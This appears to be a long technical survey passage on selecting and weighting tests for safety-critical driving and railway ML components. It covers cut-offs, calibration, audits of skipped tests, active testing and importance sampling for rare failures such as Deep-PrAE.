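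"Agree" is the more likely reading, because the classifier's precision on the earlier data is almost the same as the 78.5% of Autoware Mini scenes on which the simulators agreed. But a rule that always predicts agreement would also have a precision of 78.5%, with a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with the classifier's 0.87. Under that rule, every scene would go to the low-fidelity simulator, which found 17 braking failures on its own, compared with 247 for SimFusion.

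## Setting the cut-off: effort saved against failures missed

A selector scores every test, but engineers must choose the score above which a test runs. With a lower cut-off, they find more failures but save less effort. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 driving scenarios, 200 would fail. At one cut-off, engineers run 2,000 scenarios and find 190 failures, a failure recall of 95%. The other 8,000 scenarios, the skipped set, contain the remaining ten failures, a rate of 0.125%.

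### Drawing the recall-effort curve

To see what other cut-offs would do, engineers need tests with known results that the selector did not train on. They sort these tests from highest score to lowest and, at each test, plot the share of tests run so far on the horizontal axis and the share of all failures found so far on the vertical axis. Random order gives a straight diagonal line. A perfect selector would find every failure after running 2% of this pool.

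The table gives six points on an invented curve for the pool. The fourth column is the failure rate among the tests added since the row above.

| Tests run | Failures found | Failure recall | Failure rate among added tests | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | 55% | 55% | 98.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 150 | 75% | 13.3% | 96.0% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 87.5% | 5% | 91.5% | 0.29 | 0.79 |
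| 2,000 | 190 | 95% | 1.5% | 81.8% | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 197 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 61.9% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100% | 0.05% | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 runs finds one more failure for every 67 additional runs, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 finds one for every 286. Drawing the curve requires results for low-scoring tests, which is why the recall figures missing from the 2025 lane-keeping competition matter so much.

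### Where the usual scores put the cut-off

Accuracy is highest at 200 tests, where the selector misses 90 of the 200 failures. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that maximising accuracy means treating a missed failure and a wasted run as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers of this kind at two of the conferences.

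F1 is also highest at 200 tests, but it doesn't count the passing tests that the selector correctly skips, which are the effort saved. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures by two criteria, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first was that a model with wrong probabilities must not be able to outscore one with the right ones. The second was that the measure must either account properly for the consequences of errors or leave them out altogether.

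The Youden index is failure recall plus the share of passing tests skipped, minus one. It is highest at 1,000 tests, where 25 failures are missed. Van Calster and colleagues explain that maximising the index weights the two rates equally and implicitly puts the cut-off at the overall failure rate, here 2%. In this pool, one missed failure counts as much as 49 wasted runs, because there are 49 passing tests for every failing one. In a pool with half as many failures, it would count as much as 99, although the harm from a missed failure is the same. SimFusion used this index to decide which scenes could skip realistic simulation.

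Sometimes simulator capacity sets the cut-off. If the simulators can run only 2,000 scenarios before a release, the selector chooses the 2,000 with the highest scores, and engineers can compare selectors by their recall at 2,000 scenarios.

### Weighing a run against a miss

With no fixed capacity, the cut-off depends on costs. Let c be the cost of running a test, L the cost of missing a failure and p the probability that the test would fail. Running the test costs c whether it passes or fails. Skipping it costs L if it would have failed and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L. Running is therefore cheaper when

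p × L > c, or p > c/L.

If a missed failure costs as much as 100 runs, engineers should run every test with a failure probability above 1%. Many papers, including *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), write this threshold as C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). The formula gives the same 1% if C_FP is the cost of a run and C_FN is the cost of a miss minus the cost of the run that would have prevented it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In test selection, an example of this mistake would be entering a cost of zero for a run that finds a failure, even though it uses as much simulator time as any other run.

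The next table gives the total penalty, in runs, for each of four cut-offs in the invented pool. Each total is the number of tests run plus the number of failures missed times the penalty for a miss.

| Tests run | Failures missed | Total if a miss costs 100 runs | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 3,500 | 26,000 | 251,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 102,000 |
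| 4,000 | 3 | 4,300 | 7,000 | 34,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Stopping at 2,000 tests makes sense only if a missed failure costs between about €1,300 and €5,700 (67 to 286 runs at €20 each), which is far too little for a failure that could injure someone. If a missed failure costs more than €40,000 (2,000 runs), it is cheaper to run the whole pool. The cost is lower when the skipped tests are still run before release, as they were for the German carmaker's control unit, because a missed failure then causes a delay rather than an injury.

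Some teams prefer not to weigh missed failures against testing effort explicitly, and instead require a minimum recall, such as 95%. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed recall can imply very different cut-offs depending on how common failures are and how well the model separates them from passes. They are right that the requirement still implies a trade-off between missed failures and effort. But a minimum recall is easier to agree on than how much testing is justified to prevent an injury, so a sensible compromise is to set the recall first, work out the trade-off it implies, and tighten the requirement if nobody would defend that trade-off in public.

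The loss from a miss is usually uncertain as well, so it makes sense to compare selectors over a range of losses. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, does this but is poorly suited to safety testing. Flores and colleagues show that it averages the excess loss over all values of c/L from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Only 1% of that range lies below 0.01, where a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a run. They propose a version that averages only over a range the user considers plausible.

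### Calibration when failures are rare

The rule p > c/L works only if the selector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match actual failure rates. For example, about 1% of the tests it gives a 1% chance of failure should fail. To check this, engineers group tests by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that failed.

A selector can rank tests well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 new patients, it gave a malignant tumour a higher probability than a benign one in 91% of pairs, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking the same, but no patient would then reach the recommended 10% threshold for more extensive surgery.

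The same division would leave the recall-effort curve unchanged but make the selector skip nearly everything. Naive Bayes, the best of the trained classifiers on the radar chip, tends to rank examples correctly, but its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, according to Elkan. Platt scaling, a standard correction, fits a logistic regression on tests with known results to turn scores into probabilities. It keeps the order of the tests and changes only where the cut-off falls.

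Training on balanced data, as Birchler and colleagues did for their lane-keeping selectors, also distorts probabilities, because the selector learns that half of all tests fail. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing:

true odds = model's odds × (b/(1 − b)) ÷ (t/(1 − t)),

where b is the failure rate in the pool and t the rate in the training data. With b = 0.02 and t = 0.5, a score of 0.5 means a 2% chance of failure and a score of 0.33 means 1%. Using the default cut-off of 0.5 on such a model therefore puts the cut-off at the pool's failure rate, as maximising the Youden index does. The correction assumes that the kinds of failures and passes are the same in both sets. That is doubtful when a search program generated the training scenes and the pool comes from recorded traffic.

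Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for how serious each type of error is afterwards. He adds that when failures are rare, some decision-tree methods prune the tree until it always predicts a pass, so developers may need to turn pruning off.

Even a careful check gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate among the tests with the lowest scores. In the invented pool, the last 6,000 tests contain three failures, a rate of 0.05%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.15%. If the cut-off is 0.1%, it lies inside that interval, so the check cannot show whether these tests should run.

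Conformal risk control sets a cut-off without calibrated probabilities. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the method: from tests with known results, engineers choose the least cautious setting whose error, after a correction for the size of the sample, stays within a budget. For failure recall, the condition is

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of known failures, m is how many of them the selector would skip and α is the budget. With 200 known failures and a budget of 5%, the selector may skip nine. The selector in the example skips ten, so it would need a slightly lower cut-off. A 1% budget requires at least 99 known failures with none skipped.

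The guarantee holds on average over many uses of the method, so one pool can still have a higher miss rate. It also requires the known tests and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix. Retraining the component or using a search that keeps creating new scenes can break this condition.

### Auditing the skipped set

On a new pool, engineers don't know how many failures they have skipped. They can estimate the number by running a random sample of the skipped tests. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the skipped set is below r. If the rate were r, a sample of n tests would contain no failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. They need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

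n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r), or about 3/r.

A limit of 0.2% requires about 1,500 audits without a failure. The formula applies to a very large skipped set, and for a set of 8,000 tests, about 1,370 audits would be enough. With 1,500 audits, the team runs 3,500 tests instead of 2,000, and the saving falls from 80% to 65%.

The selector in the example would probably fail this audit, even though its true rate of 0.125% is within the limit. A sample of 1,500 contains about two of the missed failures on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 13%. Drawing new samples until one contains no failures would invalidate the 95% confidence. If the team instead audits 5,800 tests and accepts up to eight failures, it keeps the 95% confidence and the selector passes about four times in five, but the saving drops to 22%.

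Stricter claims cost even more. The table gives the number of audits needed when none of them fails.

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Most failures that may remain | Audits needed | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped failure rate is below 0.2% | 15 | 1,500 | 65% |
| Failure recall is at least 99% | 1 | 6,200 | 18% |
| No failure remains | 0 | 7,600 | 4% |

To show that no failure remains, the audit must have a 95% chance of catching a single failing test, so it must include 95% of the skipped tests. Even under the weakest claim, 15 failures could remain, which would put recall at 93%.

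The number of audits needed, 3/r, does not depend on the pool's size, so audits take a smaller share of the effort in larger pools. If the team skips 800,000 of a million tests, the same 1,500 audits take 0.15% of the effort of running every test. But a failure rate just under 0.2% among the skipped tests would leave almost 1,600 failures undetected.

A failure found in an audit is also a valuable training example, because the selector scored it too low. After retraining, the selector skips a different set of tests, and that set needs a new audit.

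### When the missed failures share a cause

Suppose all ten missed failures involve a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain at night, and the whole pool contains 12 failures of this kind. The selector found two of the 12 and all 188 others, so its recall is 95% overall but 17% for this failure mode. Comparing methods by failure count can mislead in the same way. In the SimFusion experiments, the surrogate baseline found twice as many braking failures as high-fidelity testing but reached far fewer clusters.

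A random audit doesn't solve this problem. With 1,500 audits, the team has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the ten rain failures. If only two failures of a kind remain, the chance is 34%.

Quotas deal with this. Engineers list the combinations of hazard and operating condition, such as "pedestrian crossing, heavy rain, dark", and run a minimum number of randomly chosen tests from each, whatever their scores. By the same formula as before, if 59 tests of a combination all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. With 299 passes, the limit drops to 1%. For 20 combinations, a quota of 59 adds at most 1,180 runs and leaves a saving of at least 68%.

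Severity weights change the cut-off from test to test. If hitting a pedestrian is weighted the same as 10,000 test runs and scraping a kerb the same as 100, the cut-offs are 0.01% and 1%. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead allocates tests by risk by sampling cases more densely where the situation is more dangerous, and not at all where a collision is unavoidable or the vehicle has to do little or nothing. Leaving out the easy cases is reasonable when testing how a car handles conflicts, but it would miss a detector that reports an obstacle on an empty road and makes the car brake unnecessarily.

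Weights don't help if the selector is badly wrong about a hazard. If it gives rainy night scenes a failure probability of 0.001%, they stay below even the pedestrian cut-off. A protected set covers this case because its tests run every time, whatever the selector predicts. It could include every serious failure from the past and several tests for each severe hazard. Engineers should choose these tests from a hazard analysis, without looking at the scores. If they protect 500 tests and the selector would have run 100 of them anyway, the saving falls only from 80% to 76%.

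### Designing tests around possible defects

Quotas and protected sets can only draw on tests that already exist. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from the ways a learned component might go wrong and look for tests that would expose them. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the test data, such as coverage of weather conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
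2. Calculate the measure and add test data if it falls short of its target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If it does worse than before, the new tests have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with a different measure to look for other kinds of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of signs in the original test images, which had no snow, and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. A second network, which marks railway tracks in camera images, seemed well tested because its test data covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of listed conditions, but the list did not include fog. When the researchers added artificial fog, the average overlap between the network's output and the correct labels fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

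The railway example shows that a quota can't protect a condition that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan also point out that one image is enough to count a pair of conditions as covered, so engineers also need to check how many tests each combination has.

A test that produces a worse score is not always a better test. The stop-sign network missed 98.33% of the signs in images that Sahu and Carlan generated to trigger unusual patterns of neuron activity, but such images may never occur on a road. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificial cases can occur before using them. They would prefer real recordings but lacked the resources to collect them.

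For inputs that no test covers, they propose a runtime monitor, which checks each input during operation and blocks the network's output when the neuron activity looks unfamiliar. In snow, the miss rate fell from 32.6% without the monitor to 7.9% on the images the monitor accepted. They don't report how many images it rejected, which matters because a car can't drive in snow if its monitor rejects most snowy images.

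### Counting scenario coverage with SCOUT

To apply quotas to recorded drives, engineers have to know what each recording contains. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) presents a surrogate model for labelling recordings. It predicts which of 68 types of traffic conflict occur in a scene, such as a car turning across another's path, but not whether the component under test will fail. The conflict types come from a large American study of ordinary drivers.

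The data were 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from the self-driving company Nuro. An annotation tool labelled 10,000 of them. Yildiz and colleagues used 8,000 of these to fine-tune a large image-and-text model, and this "teacher" labelled the 80,000 unlabelled scenes. SCOUT learned to reproduce the teacher's labels from numbers the car's perception software had already computed, so it doesn't have to process the video again.

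On the remaining 2,000 scenes, SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the teacher and 0.58 for logistic regression. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene and the teacher took 69.4 seconds, while a person needs 10 to 15 minutes. Processing 10,000 scenes would therefore take about 20 hours with SCOUT, 193 hours with the teacher and at least 1,667 hours for a person.

Yildiz and colleagues describe their reference labels as human ground truth but also write that the annotation tool was mostly automated. The scores therefore measure agreement with that tool more than with people. Two of the teacher's results are also hard to reconcile. The teacher got every label right in 76.2% of scenes but only 84.5% of individual labels right overall, which would mean it got about two-thirds of the labels wrong in the other scenes.

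When SCOUT misses a conflict, the team runs more tests than it needs. A false positive does more harm, because a scene without the hazard then fills a place in a quota. For conflicts with a turning vehicle, SCOUT's precision was 0.79, so about two of every ten scenes counted towards that quota would not belong there. A person could check the scenes in the severe-hazard quotas, which are a small part of the collection.

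### Sampling from a model of the operating conditions

Quotas set a minimum number of tests for each hazard, but they don't account for how often each situation occurs in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) derives tests from a statistical description of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Its main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains.

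The method starts with a structured list of everything that can occur, such as signals, curves, weather and people near the track. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. An abstract test case combines one class from each property. The engineers specify how common each class is and how the properties depend on each other, for instance that fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. An algorithm uses this to calculate the probability of every abstract case. The engineers then sample abstract cases according to these probabilities and turn each one into a concrete test by choosing exact values within its classes.

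Wiesbrock shows why the proportions in the test data matter, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Engineers can also reweight old test results to match the modelled proportions, provided the old tests include every relevant combination.

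The report gives a formula for deciding when to stop testing. To distinguish a true failure rate p from a higher limit p₀, the number of tests must satisfy

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the chance of rejecting a component whose failure rate is p, β is the chance of accepting one whose rate is at the limit p₀, and each z is the matching value from the normal distribution. With p₀ = 0.2%, p = 0.1%, α = 20% and β = 5%, the formula gives about 10,000 tests. Engineers who are used to treating α as the safety margin could misread these values, because β is the chance of the dangerous error here.

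The result is only as accurate as the modelled probabilities. Ideally, engineers would divide the classes until every test within a class is equally likely to fail, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice. The report cites earlier experiments in which even rough models gave better estimates than test sets that ignore how common each situation is.

Representative sampling also does little for rare hazards. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 situations will probably not appear among 10,000 tests, so a team that samples this way still needs quotas and protected tests. A good average can also hide a much higher failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses people with light skin on the tracks once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million,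 the limit in the example. Applying the limit to each group solves this problem, but each group then needs its own tests, with all other conditions in their usual proportions. Showing a rate of one in 100 million with 95% confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure for each group, far more than anyone could run on a real railway.

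## Estimating a failure rate from selected tests

Besides finding failures, safety engineers need to know how often the component will fail in use. The raw failure rate among selected tests greatly overestimates this, because the selector favours tests that are likely to fail.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. The researchers simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of a commercial self-driving truck, and added random errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. When they drew the errors from an assumed noise distribution, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. They then trained a program to choose harmful errors, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. The 94.6% measures how good the program is at causing collisions. Only the first 2,000 runs are evidence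 about the truck's collision rate, which they show is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, if the noise distribution is right.

### Weighting each group by its size

The selector chose 2,000 of the 10,000 scenarios from the previous section and skipped the other 8,000. Suppose the engineers can run only 1,500 tests and don't know how many scenarios would fail. They randomly pick 1,000 of the selected scenarios and 500 of the skipped ones.

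| Group | Share of pool | Tests run | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 20% | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% | 1.90% |
| Skipped | 80% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| Both | 100% | 1,500 | 96 | 6.4% | 2.06% |

The raw rate of 6.4% is more than three times the true rate of 2%, because two-thirds of the tests came from a group that makes up only a fifth of the pool. Multiplying each group's rate by its share of the pool and adding the results gives 2.06%. This estimate is also more precise than one from 1,500 tests picked at random from the whole pool. Matching its precision with random picking would take about 3,800 tests.

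The single failure in the skipped set gives only a rough estimate of its failure rate, though. If 0.95% of the skipped scenarios would fail, a sample of 500 would still contain at most one failure about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.95%, almost five times the estimate. Because the skipped set makes up 80% of the pool, this uncertainty could add 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Uncertainty about the selected group, whose upper bound is about 11.2%, could add only about 0.3 points.

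To bound the failure rate of the whole pool with 95% confidence, the engineers can calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each group and average the two, weighted by group size. This gives an upper bound of about 3.2%, which they can report alongside the estimate of 2.06%.

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, a common shortcut, makes the upper bound for the skipped set too low, at 0.53% instead of 0.95%. If the 500 tests had contained no failures, the bound would have been zero. The shortcut relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are only one or two failures.

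Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate in a test pool may not match the failure rate on the road. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) states that random picks from a pool give an unbiased estimate only if the pool itself comes from the distribution of interest. A pool that a search program filled with dangerous scenes does not meet this condition, so engineers have to reweight its results to match the operational design domain, as in Wiesbrock's method.

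*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes an aircraft system that warns pilots about terrain. A test finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning comes too late. This proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often the combination occurs across the fleet.

### Active testing

Engineers can use a surrogate model to give each input its own probability of selection, instead of dividing inputs into two groups. In *Active Testing*, Kossen and colleagues train a surrogate to predict the right answers, use it to estimate the component's expected error on each input, and draw inputs with probability proportional to that estimate. After each draw, a person labels the input, and the surrogate can be retrained.

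A weighted average called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator) then removes the bias from the uneven drawing:

estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ v_m × L(f(x_m), y_m),

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1].

N is the number of inputs in the pool, and M is the number the engineers label. The sum runs over the draws m = 1 to M. At step m, x_m is the input drawn, q_m is the probability of drawing it, and v_m is its weight. The right answer for that input is y_m, and the component's output is f(x_m). L is the loss, which for a failure rate is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

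At step m, N − m + 1 inputs remain. If all of them are equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. Suppose the engineers plan to label 1,500 of 10,000 inputs, so that an equal chance at the first step would be 1 in 10,000. If the first input picked had ten times that chance, its weight is about 0.24. If it had a tenth of that chance, its weight is about 8.7, because it represents many similar inputs that the engineers will probably never label.

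The factor (N − M)/(N − m) accounts for drawing inputs without replacement. If the engineers label the whole pool, every weight becomes 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average.

Every input needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for inputs that could never be drawn. If the 8,000 skipped scenarios had no chance, the estimate would centre on 1.9% instead of 2%, however many of the other scenarios the engineers ran. The error is small in this pool but would be large if the selector had missed a common failure mode. A tiny chance is also a problem, because an input with a tiny chance gets an enormous weight if it is drawn, and can greatly change the estimate. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every input.

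The quality of the surrogate affects how precise the estimate is, but a bad surrogate does not bias it. Kossen and colleagues tried using the network under test as its own surrogate. On clothing images, with a network trained on only 250 examples, this did worse than choosing images to label at random. The network was confident in some of its worst errors, so it predicted a very low loss for them. A random forest, which is a different kind of model and makes different mistakes, worked best on that task. On larger tasks, they used ensembles of networks.

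With these ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the more complex CIFAR-100. These classifiers make errors often enough for a modest sample to include some, so the results do not show how many labels the method would save when failures occur once in a million inputs.

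### Relying on the surrogate's predictions

LURE uses the surrogate only to decide which inputs to label. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen and colleagues drop the weights and let the surrogate supply the estimate:

estimated loss = (1/N) × Σ (loss that the surrogate predicts for input i),

where the sum covers every input in the pool. The labels serve only to train the surrogate. Engineers can therefore choose whichever inputs would teach it most, without keeping track of probabilities. Kossen and colleagues choose inputs on which the surrogate is uncertain in ways that more data could resolve, and give priority to those that matter most for the estimated loss.

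When the test data resembled the training data, a surrogate that had seen none of the test labels estimated the loss on pools of 2,000 images more accurately than LURE did with up to 50 labels.

The results depended on retraining when the test data included a class missing from the training data. Kossen and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 2,000 images with no sevens, then estimated its loss on 60,000 images that included sevens. With regular retraining, the surrogate's estimate was again better than LURE's. Without retraining, both methods performed poorly, however many labels they used.

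For a safety claim, this dependence on the surrogate is a serious weakness. Suppose a surrogate gives each of the 8,000 skipped scenarios a failure probability of 0.01%. Its estimate then includes only 0.8 failures from the skipped set, when there are ten. The same error that led the selector to skip those scenarios also makes the estimate too low. LURE would still be right on average, because it would occasionally draw some of these scenarios and give them large weights.

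Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the predictions without having to trust them. Suppose the surrogate's predicted failure rate averages 2.5% over the whole pool, which engineers can calculate exactly because predictions cost almost nothing. If the weighted predictions for the labelled inputs average 2.8%, the sample probably contains slightly too many risky inputs, and the engineers can lower their estimate to compensate. The formula is

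estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ v_m × [ℓ_m − λ(p_m − P)],

where ℓ_m is the true loss on a labelled input, p_m is the predicted loss on the same input, P is the average predicted loss over the pool, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ at zero, this is LURE.

For any fixed λ, bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With the best λ and the same drawing probabilities, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the LURE estimate alone, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 64%. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for a surrogate that predicts losses well and λ = ½ for a weaker one.

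They also derive confidence intervals, but these become exact only as the number of labels grows. A sample with one or two failures counts as small here, even if it contains hundreds of tests. Ray and Thakkar set a stricter standard for certification, requiring a bound that holds for any number of tests, even if engineers watch the results come in and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way makes ordinary intervals less reliable than their stated confidence level.

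### Importance sampling for very rare failures

If one drive in 100 million ends in a crash, a pool of 10,000 drives almost certainly contains no crashes, so no method of choosing tests from the pool will help estimate the crash rate. Engineers need a probability model of the driving conditions, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, from which they can generate as many drives as they like. Plain random simulation is still impractical, because estimating a failure rate μ with a standard error of 10% of μ takes about 100/μ runs, or ten billion in this case.

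Importance sampling draws conditions from a different distribution, one that makes failures common, and then corrects for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × I(x_i), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here n is the number of runs, I(x_i) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, p(x) is how likely conditions x are to occur in use, and q(x) is how likely the sampler is to draw them. If the sampler draws some conditions 1,000 times as often as they occur in use, each failure under those conditions counts as one-thousandth of a failure. A common way to choose q is to train a surrogate on earlier runs, use it to map roughly where failures lie, and concentrate the sampling there (*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, 2026).

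### How a missed region stays hidden

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can greatly underestimate a failure rate while every visible sign suggests the estimate is accurate. The theorem covers a quantity that follows a bell curve and causes a failure when it is very high or very low.

In an invented example, the quantity is a crosswind, measured in standard deviations. A car leaves its lane if a gust from the left exceeds 4 or a gust from the right exceeds 3. The engineers have noticed only the failures caused by gusts from the left, so they sample from a distribution centred on a left gust of 4.

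| | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a failing gust from the left | 0.0032% |
| Probability of a failing gust from the right | 0.135% |
| True failure rate | 0.138% |
| Likely estimate after 10,000 runs | 0.0032% |
| Measured standard error | about 2% of the estimate |

The estimate is about 44 times too low, yet its measured error is small. Importance sampling is still unbiased because about one draw in 800 billion would be a failing gust from the right, and its weight (at least 485 million) would be large enough to make the average over endless repetitions correct. But such a draw would almost never occur in any campaign that engineers could run. Arief and colleagues show that as failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the measured one very probably stays modest.

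The remedy is to centre the sampling on every dominating point. In the simplest case, a dominating point is the most likely failure-causing condition in one part of the dangerous region. The crosswind example has two, a gust of 4 from the left and a gust of 3 from the right. A sampler that draws half its gusts around each would give an accurate estimate.

Standard methods can miss dominating points without warning. Arief and colleagues tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points, where they could calculate the true probability of failure. The cross-entropy method moves its sampler step by step towards the most dangerous runs. When the sampler used a single bell curve, it found only one dominating point and underestimated the probability by about half, although its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. It worked well with two bell curves. Adaptive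 multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies and varies the runs closest to failure, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

Adding more bell curves isn't always enough. In the extended version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the dangerous region is everything outside a five-dimensional ball, so it has infinitely many dominating points. The cross-entropy method underestimated the probability even with 75 bell curves.

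The truck simulations suggest that this can happen with real software. Warner and colleagues warn that their most productive search program is prone to mode collapse, in which all the failures it finds follow one pattern. A second program caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but those collisions were more varied and resulted from sensor errors that were much more likely to occur. Finding failures at a high rate is therefore a poor reason to trust a sampler's estimate of risk.

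### Deep-PrAE step by step

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, gives up on estimating the failure rate exactly and estimates an upper bound instead. It deliberately makes the dangerous region too large, so that mistakes in learning its shape can only raise the answer. The method has five steps:

1. Run simulations with any sampler that reaches some failures, and record which runs pass and which fail.
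2. For each run that passed, mark as safe all conditions that are milder in every respect. With two conditions, this is a rectangle between the mildest point and the passing run. Together, the rectangles form the known safe region.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then adjust its threshold until everything it predicts to be safe lies inside the known safe region. The rest is the outer approximation of the dangerous region.
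4. Find the most likely condition in the outer approximation, which is the first dominating point. Cut away the part of the region that this point accounts for, find the most likely condition in what remains, and continue until nothing is left.
5. Draw samples around all the dominating points, weight them as in ordinary importance sampling, and add up the weight of those that fall inside the outer approximation. Dividing by the number of samples gives the estimated upper bound.

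Suppose a car stopped safely when the vehicle ahead braked at 4 m/s² on a road with a slipperiness of 3 on some scale. Step 2 then marks every combination of gentler braking and better grip as safe. Step 3 needs the network because the edge of these rectangles is jagged, and each corner can become a dominating point. In the two-dimensional problem, the rectangles alone gave 64 dominating points, while the network gave the correct number, two.

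The last step needs no further simulation, because the network classifies each sample as inside or outside the outer approximation. A similar procedure with a region that is deliberately too small gives a lower bound on the failure rate, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds shows how much uncertainty the method leaves.

### What Deep-PrAE assumes

The guarantee depends on orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if some conditions cause a failure, making any of them more extreme must also cause a failure. This assumption is plausible for a car following another car, since harder braking by the car in front leaves less room to stop.

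This assumption is false for many other hazards. A slow pedestrian may not have reached the car's lane when the car passes, and a fast one may already have crossed it, so the car hits only pedestrians walking at speeds in between. If a run with a fast pedestrian passed, step 2 would mark all slower speeds as safe, including the ones that lead to a collision. The "upper bound" could then be too low, and testers could not detect the error from the results. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no guarantee in such cases and suggest looking for a transformation of the inputs that restores the ordering.

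Engineers must also know the probability distribution of the conditions. The first version of the method requires normal distributions (bell curves), while the extended version covers most light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values become rare very quickly. If real drivers brake violently more often than the model assumes, the bound is valid only for the model.

### The car-following experiment

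Arief and colleagues applied Deep-PrAE to a simulated automated car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's throttle or braking changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random numbers per drive. The automated car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. A crash occurs if the gap between the cars drops below zero.

With 10,000 samples per method, plain random simulation produced no crashes. In the setting with the weakest brakes, Deep-PrAE used 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the rectangles alone, and found them in a quarter of the time. Its relative error was about a third as large. The simplest cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those from more flexible samplers, so both methods probably missed part of the dangerous region.

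Arief and colleagues calculate that Deep-PrAE takes only 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with a relative error of around 1%. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. Even that seems too short, because at a tenth of a second per run, 3.7 months allows about 100 million runs, which would include only one crash on average if the crash rate were one in 100 million.

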